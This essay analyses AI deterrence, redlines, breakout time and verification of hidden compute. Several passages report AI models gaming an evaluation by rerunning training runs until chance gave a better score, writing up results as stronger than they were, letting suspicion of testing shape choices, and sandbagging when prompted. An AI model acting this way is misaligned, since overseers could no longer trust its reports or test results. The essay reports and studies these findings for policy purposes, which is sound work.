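Some people think AI has already reached human-level cognition. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither named a definition or a test. Tests do not settle the question either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals for themselves, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

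AI models look less capable when they are tested on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for an employee.

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind define AGI differently. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said AGI was close when it launched an institute to study the consequences. Demis Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. In 2025 he publicly estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030. Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive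 tasks people typically can. In 2025 he put the chance of that by 2028 at about 50%. Both forecasts are about the whole field, but applied to a leading program like OpenAI's, they put AGI about two years apart. At least part of that gap exists because Hassabis sets a higher bar.

The evidence on automated research is better but just as hard to summarize. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarized the company's next set of figures, which came out in November. In October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed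 without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

One more doubling in seven months would bring the shorter tasks to 92% by May 2027. But OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise is not a reliable measure of ability. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI added in September that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

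Epoch AI tested something closer to full automation by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

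Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. The newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D" but that progress has been "exceptionally fast". Their test covers released models, and a nervous rival would worry more about unreleased ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

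OpenAI may already have crossed one of its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On August 7, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets those thresholds. The 2025 version of the policy applies that label to, among other things, models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI responded by moving work on Astra into more secure research environments. A foreign government could take this as proof that OpenAI had a cyberweapon or that it handles such discoveries responsibly.

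A decisive lead looks much further off. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Wildeford and Delaney's view that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. They also argue that recursion could make such a gap impossible to close. If so, how far OpenAI is from a decisive lead depends mostly on how far it is from recursion.

So two officials in Beijing could disagree about how to respond without either saying anything false. One could argue for alarm by citing the doubled success rate, Brockman's remark and the cyber finding, and the other for patience by citing the 54% of tasks that agents did not finish alone, Epoch's 15% and the fact that people still choose OpenAI's research directions.

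### The dispute over recursion as a redline

MAIM's advocates favor recursion as a redline because they think rivals could detect it and stop it in time. David Abecassis disputes this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that a redline must be one that a state has to cross before it can do what its rivals fear, that the rivals must be able to monitor it, and that both sides must know what counts as crossing it.

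Abecassis thinks recursion comes too late to meet the second requirement. A rival that waits until a developer deploys systems capable of recursion has waited until the last possible moment. The same systems do acceptable work such as software development, and the step from that work to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal may be very short. He adds that some people expect recursion to move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond.

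A developer could also use what strategists call salami tactics, advancing in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. OpenAI's figures fit this worry well, since the share of tasks that its agents completed alone doubled in seven months, with no particular day on which the agents took over.

Abecassis also finds problems with drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make recursion possible. Any model that advances programming in general probably advances AI research as well, so the line would cover ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. They can also make a finished model considerably more capable with further training or better supporting software, so a model that tests below the line in January may test above it in June. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

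Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. They add that if this proved too short, the monitoring that MAIM calls for could support earlier redlines with wider margins. Abecassis had anticipated part of this reply and considers it circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency but need transparency before they can tie the threat to a redline they can monitor. Spying may provide enough information to start with, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. It would have to distinguish a recursion from heavy but supervised use of agents, which is hard to do from outside.

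The argument about speed is also less decisive than it looks, because nobody has observed a recursion and both sides rely on forecasts. Even if a recursion lasted a year, a rival could not use the months before it realized the recursion had begun, and a state using salami tactics would advance in small steps during those months.

Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that a threat can deter without a precise line. They agree that "AGI" is too empty a trigger to shape anyone's behavior, and the quarrel over Astra suggests they are right. But they note that the United States might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody has specified how severe the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on the mild early steps of the escalation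 ladder as a warning.

Ambiguity of this sort may deter, but it does little to reassure. A state can easily stay well away from attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company approaches the threshold in the ordinary course of business and cannot show that it is on the safe side without knowing where the threshold is. The legal comparison also leaves out the courts, which decide what was reasonable after hearing both parties. Here, the government that feels threatened would be the judge. If it misread a harmless program, the sabotage it meant as a warning would be a response to a false alarm.

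### Gradual progress and the period before AGI

Mazarr doubts that there will be a distinct threshold to cross. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly from "a thousand incremental steps", with fields such as biology and strategic decision-making lagging because cause and effect are so hard to separate in them. Like Fearon, he expects practical advantages to take years to follow. If he is right, no single moment would offer one state absolute dominance, and a rival would have no obvious moment to attack.

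The evidence for unevenness is strong. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures that show acceleration are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This unevenness should not reassure a rival much, because programming and mathematics are a large part of AI research. Progress in them could lead to recursion while AI was still mediocre at most other things.

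Gradual progress also leaves a developer without a clear threshold to measure its distance from. If no single step matters much, a rival has no particular reason to attack today, but the developer can never show that the dangerous step is still ahead. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expect a sudden and decisive advantage may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, sees this uncertainty as the main danger. In the Perry World House collection, she calls the period before AGI the "pre-AGI zone", in which states do not know one another's capabilities, intentions or thresholds and tend to assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a fast race that everyone can observe would be safer than a slow and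 opaque one, because it would shorten the dangerous period and help states form the same expectations.

Most of the benefit in her argument comes from visibility, however, which is separate from speed. A faster race would give a government less time to check whether an alarm was real. Experts also disagree about how long the zone will last. In 2025, Kreps estimated that full AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2055. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The editors had not asked their contributors to use a common definition. The zone would last about another year on Brundage's timetable and decades on Kreps's.

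### How the disagreement undermines reassurance

A truthful disclosure can cause alarm if its audience misunderstands what it measures. OpenAI reported in September that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organization. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, described this as "more than three days of research output" per human day. But the figure measures running time, and an agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that fails. OpenAI had warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with such figures. An analyst who read only the Fortune article might conclude that the company's research had quadrupled.

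Good news about one threshold may also fail to reassure a government that is worried about another. Suppose a government will attack if the probability of a dangerous crossing exceeds 20%. Its advisers give an 80% chance that automated research is the threshold that matters and a 20% chance that it is cyber capability. The developer provides solid evidence about research that lowers the estimated chance of crossing that threshold from 25% to 7%. It discloses nothing about cyber capability, and the government puts the chance of crossing that threshold at 80%. The combined probability is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 80%, or about 22%, so the government still attacks. The developer should have found out what the government feared before deciding what to disclose.

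A state that wants to look harmless can choose whichever threshold makes its program seem least advanced. This is easy with the recursion threshold, which covers only fully autonomous research. A laboratory could have one person approve each new experiment with a click and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous. Companies courting investors and customers are tempted instead to announce that AGI has arrived. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the meaning of the term has slipped since it left the technical literature. Foreign analysts therefore have reason to discount both a government's modest statements and a company's boasts.

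The threatening state can also cheat, by lowering its threshold. Suppose a developer proves that its agents complete fewer than half of their research tasks alone, and the threatening state then announces that a third is too many. The developer has given up information about its program and is no safer. If it expects this, it will probably disclose nothing.

### Shared indicators, tripwires and joint revision

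Two governments can agree on which indicators to track without agreeing on what AGI is. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI has renewed a proposal for AI laboratories to publish indicators of self-improvement and wants governments to make such tracking mandatory. Possible indicators include the share of long research tasks that agents finish without help, results on tests like Epoch's, and the share of research decisions that people still make. Kreps suggests using published evaluations and computing footprints.

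Several indicators are much better than one if governments combine them sensibly. For example, five indicators might each flag 80% of the programs near the threshold and 10% of those far from it.

| Rule for a joint alarm | Near programs caught | Far programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | Over 99% | 41% |
| At least three of the five | 94% | About 1% |
| All five | 33% | Less than 0.01% |

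Under the three-of-five rule, a government that began with a 25% estimate would lower it to about 2% if there was no joint alarm. These figures assume that the indicators err independently, and real ones would not. If four of the five came from the same laboratory's records, one deception could corrupt all four. Epoch's experience suggests that an indicator that relied on AI systems' own accounts of their research would have overstated their progress. Publishing profiles of a model's strengths and weaknesses, as Morris and colleagues propose, would help by showing which abilities were advancing instead of hiding them in an average.

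Early tripwires would leave more time to respond. Abecassis wants redlines set much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Outsiders can monitor those more easily than they can monitor research, and he accepts that such redlines would delay some of AI's benefits. But the earlier the line, the more harmless programs would cross it. The Chinese cloud computing service in Arnold's example would cross a line based on chips, and so would every large American AI company. An early tripwire is a reasonable basis for asking questions or requesting an inspection, but using it to trigger sabotage would make attacks on harmless programs a matter of policy.

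Any list of indicators will also become outdated as models outgrow the tests and methods change. OpenAI, for example, changed its method of estimating task success for its November comparison. The talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would let states revise their redlines in response. Regular revision could help a state that is far from the threshold, which would learn what its rival currently fears and could choose its evidence accordingly. It could also give a rival a legitimate-looking way to move the redlines whenever it liked. To prevent that, the two governments could agree that a change takes effect only after both accept it and a notice period has passed, and that neither will punish work that was permissible when it began. However, either side could then block an update, and the two might go on monitoring a threshold that no longer had much to do with the danger.

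## Breakout time as a measure of distance

Nuclear experts measure how close a country is to a bomb by its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, working at full effort from today. An AI program's breakout time is how long it would need to reach the AGI threshold at full effort.

### The nuclear calculation

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to below 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for a bomb. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb.

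Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of work. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors, it takes only about 1,500. A country with a large stock of reactor-grade uranium has therefore done nearly three quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb without making anything unusual for a civilian program. Its breakout time in years is the remaining work divided by the work its centrifuges together do in a year.

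Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and ran about 10,000 centrifuges of its oldest type, each doing about 0.9 units a year. The 1,500 units needed for breakout would have taken 1,500/(10,000 × 0.9) = 0.17 years, or about two months. American officials estimated two to three months at the time.

The deal aimed to lengthen breakout time to at least a year. It limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges of the old type for ten years. For fifteen years, it capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That stock could supply about a quarter of the material for a bomb, and Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. The whole job would have taken about 4,400 units of enrichment work, and the permitted centrifuges could do about 4,600 a year, so breakout time came to roughly a year.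 These figures are approximate, because the work required also depends on how much uranium a country is willing to waste.

Critics point out that enriched uranium is not yet a weapon. A country must still turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, build the explosives that set it off and fit the weapon to a missile, which could take many months more. Breakout time can also greatly overstate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, because it covers only the facilities outsiders know about. Iran built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, and a government that wanted a bomb might prefer another hidden plant to one that inspectors monitor with cameras.

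### How much warning a rival needs

A long breakout time reassures a rival because it lets the rival wait. For that, it has to satisfy this condition:

breakout time > time to detect + time to verify + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose a government would need two months to notice that a program had begun an all-out effort, one month to rule out a mistake, one to decide what to do and two to carry out the sabotage, for a total of six months. If the program's breakout time is 15 months, the government would have 13 months left after detecting the effort and would need only four of them, so it gives up little by waiting now. If breakout time is five months, the government might act too late, so it has a reason to attack before it sees any sign of an all-out effort.

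The same program can therefore be safe from a rival with good intelligence but in danger from one with poor intelligence. A developer that helps its rival detect a breakout sooner gains as much as if it lengthened its breakout time by the same amount. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the extreme case, an agreement that states could verify almost in real time, and reasons that a cheater would then have to make its decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. Arnold worries that progress might be that fast.

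### An AI version of breakout time

AI has no enriched uranium to weigh, but effective compute can play a similar part. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose the threshold needs k times a program's current effective compute, and this grows g-fold a year. After t years the program has g^t times as much as today, so it reaches the threshold when g^t = k, or

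t = ln(k)/ln(g).

If k = 36 and algorithms improve sixfold a year while hardware stays fixed, breakout time is two years, because 6 × 6 = 36. If the developer also triples its hardware every year, effective compute grows 18-fold a year and breakout time falls to about 15 months. If algorithmic gains then rise to 36-fold a year while hardware keeps tripling, effective compute grows 108-fold a year and breakout time is about nine months.

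| Growth needed (k) | Algorithms only, g = 6 | Hardware also triples, g = 18 | Faster algorithms too, g = 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 36 | 24 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 46 months | 29 months | 18 months |

All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for any of the thresholds that strategists discuss. Because the formula uses logarithms, large errors in k cause smaller errors in breakout time. For example, raising k from 36 to 1,000 about doubles breakout time. The government that needs six months to respond could wait and still have time to respond in every case except the one at the top right.

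### Evidence on the pace of progress

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts AI models and benchmarks on a common scale and uses it to estimate how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of ability was falling.

A smaller experiment found a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public model designs and training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the algorithms-only breakout time for k = 36 would be nearly six years instead of two.

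Part of the gap may come from scale, since their largest training runs used about a millionth of the computation behind a frontier model. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth in AI research, explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that some innovations help very little in small runs but a lot in large ones. This dependence on scale also means the two-year figure may be somewhat too short. Companies usually measure their algorithmic gains while their hardware is growing, which makes the gains look larger than they would on fixed hardware. In a hypothetical example, an apparent gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold on fixed hardware. Davidson guesses the real bias is small.

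More recent evidence points to faster progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026) calls this loss log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

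A company can also lower the loss by using more hardware, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests another explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its spare hardware to use. If so, the steep fall came mostly from clearing a backlog, and a rival that put it into the formula as a lasting growth rate could easily raise a false alarm.

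The evidence from Anthropic is harder to explain as a backlog. METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the assessment found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

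If ability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace halves breakout time. The 15-month case would fall to about seven months, with a range of five to eleven. The nine-month case implies a 1.6-fold acceleration, well within METR's range. A foreign government would have trouble checking any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

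Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a further reason to distrust outside estimates in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. An analyst who overestimates a model's training compute by a factor of three will underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by the same factor. Estimated growth rates are still correct if that factor stays the same every year, but if it grows, the analyst will underestimate algorithmic progress and expect too much from limits on hardware.

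Researchers still need hardware to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cotra's simple model gives equal weight to researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In that model, AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive to double Anthropic's overall pace, because limited hardware slows their work.

### Where the calculation breaks down

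The least certain input is k. Physicists can calculate how much uranium a bomb needs, but no theory predicts how much effective compute fully automated AI research needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also find it plausible that developers could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher using only the stages of training that follow pretraining.

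A rival that relies on pretraining loss cannot see progress from those later stages. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149 for them, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A distance estimate based on loss would have barely changed in that time, even though the models became far more useful.

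A developer could also inflate its model's loss to look further from the threshold. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree about whether an unusual training method was a trick.

The formula also assumes that a program carries on growing as before, while a breakout is by definition a sudden change of effort. If a developer can multiply its effective compute m-fold at once, the time left is

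t = (ln(k) − ln(m))/ln(g).

Theft is one way to shorten breakout time. If a program in the 15-month case stole algorithms six times as efficient as its own, its breakout time would fall to about seven months. Stealing a model that had crossed the threshold would cut it to almost nothing.

A developer can also shorten its breakout time by redirecting chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. In a slower version of the same company, that share is 19%, and customers get most of the rest. Moving from 19% back to 64% would give research about 3.4 times as much computing power. If effective compute rose in proportion, breakout time would fall from 15 months to about ten. If the developer also stole the better algorithms, it would fall to less than three months. Hidden chips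 have the same effect, except that the rival does not know m, and finding them is a separate problem.

Finally, AI research may speed itself up. Suppose the first sixfold gain in algorithms takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. With k = 36 and fixed hardware, breakout time is 18 months, compared with 24 at a constant pace. However large k is, breakout time never exceeds 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. But ideas also become harder to find. If each sixfold gain took 50% longer than the last, breakout time for k = 36 would be 30 months.

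Davidson uses r for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the simple models he describes, once AI has automated the research, progress on fixed hardware accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. He urges AI companies to publish the data that would help outsiders estimate r. For a rival, r may matter more than the current pace, because two programs with the same breakout time on today's trend could be very different distances from the threshold.

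### A point estimate, a range or a guaranteed minimum

Because so many of the inputs are uncertain, a developer that simply announced "15 months" would give its rival very little to rely on. Forecasts can also change abruptly. Before METR's report, the most bullish of the forecasters on the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland and colleagues all thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

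A range is more honest than a single number, and more useful to a rival deciding whether to attack. A government that needs six months to respond cares mainly about the chance that breakout time is shorter than that. If it would attack when that chance exceeded 20%, it would wait if the estimate were 5 to 29 months with a 10% chance of less than six. It would attack if the same range came with a 30% chance of less than six, even though the middle of the range might still be 15 months. An honest developer with a very uncertain program may therefore frighten its rival more by publishing the full range than by publishing a single number.

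A guaranteed minimum avoids this by limiting what the developer can do, so the rival needs fewer forecasts. Under the Iran deal, for example, the permitted centrifuges could not quickly produce the material for a bomb, so inspectors did not have to know whether Iran wanted one.

Some proposals for AI treaties try to set a minimum breakout time by requiring notice of withdrawal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. These notice periods guarantee warning only of an open withdrawal, because a state that cheats gives no notice.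 The time needed to build a data center would also delay a state that cheats, unless it already had enough chips.

### Restrictions that would lengthen breakout time

A restriction can slow a program while it complies but still let it catch up quickly once it stops. Suppose a developer in the 15-month case agrees not to train a stronger model for a year but keeps buying chips and improving its algorithms. At the end of the year, it has 18 times as much effective compute available and needs only another doubling, which takes about three months. By this formula, its breakout time is the same as it would have been without the agreement. It would still have to do the training run, which gw puts at three to four months for the largest models, based on outside estimates.

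Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang and warn that others could steal it. They still think a limit on pretraining loss would help because it would provide more time, but they would much prefer a limit that also restricted algorithmic progress.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how an overhang shortens a rival's time to respond. Two countries pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap in capability has not changed. Monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth once this time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 32. The numbers are illustrative,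 and the model leaves out the risk that monitoring reveals military secrets.

In the illustration, stopping hardware growth would lengthen breakout time from 15 months to 24. Taking away hardware a developer already has would lengthen it further. If research depends equally on labor and on computing power for experiments, as in Cotra's model, cutting that computing power to a quarter would halve the pace of algorithmic progress. Breakout time on fixed hardware would then rise from 24 months to 48, as long as the developer could not get the chips back.

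That condition matters for proposals such as Larsen and Dean's, which would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But that delay is not a guaranteed minimum, because the chips would still be in the company's data centers, serving customers, and the company could switch them back to research much faster than it could build new ones.

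Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and put thousands of centrifuges into monitored storage, so it could not quickly recover what it had given up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a similar option, under which states would move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. Algorithms are harder to hand over, because the researchers who developed them still know how they work. Even a permanent limit on hardware would therefore have to become stricter as algorithms improved, or breakout time would gradually shrink again.

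## Showing that no near-threshold system exists

A breakout estimate assumes that the rival knows what the developer has today. If the rival doubts this, the developer has to show that something does not exist, which means persuading the rival of three claims:

- The systems it has declared are as weak as it says.
- It is not hiding a stronger system at the sites it has declared.
- It has no undeclared sites.

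Inspectors can check the first claim by testing the declared models, the second by examining training records and monitoring the declared chips, and the third through chip sales records and physical searches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way and points out that a cheater will choose whichever part is easiest to beat. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false statements about declared models and 80% of hidden work at declared sites, but only 30% of hidden sites. A careful cheater would build a hidden site and escape detection 70% of the time.

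### What tests of declared models can prove

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did that day. A low score is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do, because better prompts, tools or further training might have raised it. A rival that saw only the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have badly underestimated the model. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by trying to improve the model themselves. If weeks of effort add little, a low score becomes more convincing, but somebody may still find a method that the inspectors did not try.

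Models may also recognize that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

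The 96% figure comes from tests of the model's behavior, not its capabilities, and a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring a change in behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's automated audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the change.

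A rival has more reason to worry about a developer that makes its model fail on purpose. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of earlier AISI research, says that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, though AISI had not yet seen them do it spontaneously. The lack of spontaneous cases would do little to reassure a rival, since a cheating developer would supply the prompt. Inspectors would therefore want to run the model under their own instructions and train it on correct answers, which might stop it from underperforming.

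Even perfect tests of every public model would miss the models that a developer keeps to itself. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. An analyst who tested only OpenAI's products would have learned what this model could do only when OpenAI chose to publish. Success in mathematics does not prove that the company is close to recursion, but it shows that public releases understate what a developer has. The same limit applies to the open models of leading Chinese firms, which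 Arnold counts as a source of transparency.

### Bounding hidden systems by their inputs

Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished model directly, because it is a file that fits on a few disks. The chips that train it are much harder to hide, so most verification proposals rely on compute accounting. Inspectors count the chips, work out how much computation they could have done, and subtract the work that the developer can document. The remainder is the most computation that a hidden program could have used.

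#### Chip inventories

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only ASML makes the essential lithography machines. They conclude that states could track every new AI chip from the factory to a data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location after that. The chip responds to signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its response limits how far it can be from each server. The paper cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

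Both measures are still proposals, and neither would find chips that somebody has already hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. These chips probably have many owners, most of them harmless, but a million chips is far too high an upper limit on a hidden program to reassure anyone.

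#### Power use and physical searches

Large data centers are conspicuous because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One image classifier they cite found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

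These limits apply to owners who do not try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A state might build underground or at sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal a site on the seabed, a question it says nobody had seriously investigated. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have built such sites, so a state that hired one would risk a leak.

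A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. A site like this with its own meter would stand out among homes and most businesses. Utilities already detect loads of this size. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power its meters recorded, and cut illegal cannabis growers' power theft by more than 80%.

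A site is harder to find if it draws power through the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much electricity. The United States has about 235,000 businesses that could host a 16-chip site this way. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such sites to finish within two years. Each random inspection would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one, so after 5,400 inspections the chance of missing them all would be 5%. Spread over the two years, that is 2,700 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 by the US workplace safety agency.

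This is encouraging, because 10^26 operations is a realistic size for a frontier model. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, in about 15 months 10^25 operations will be enough to train an equally capable model. A run of that size needs only 13 small sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one.

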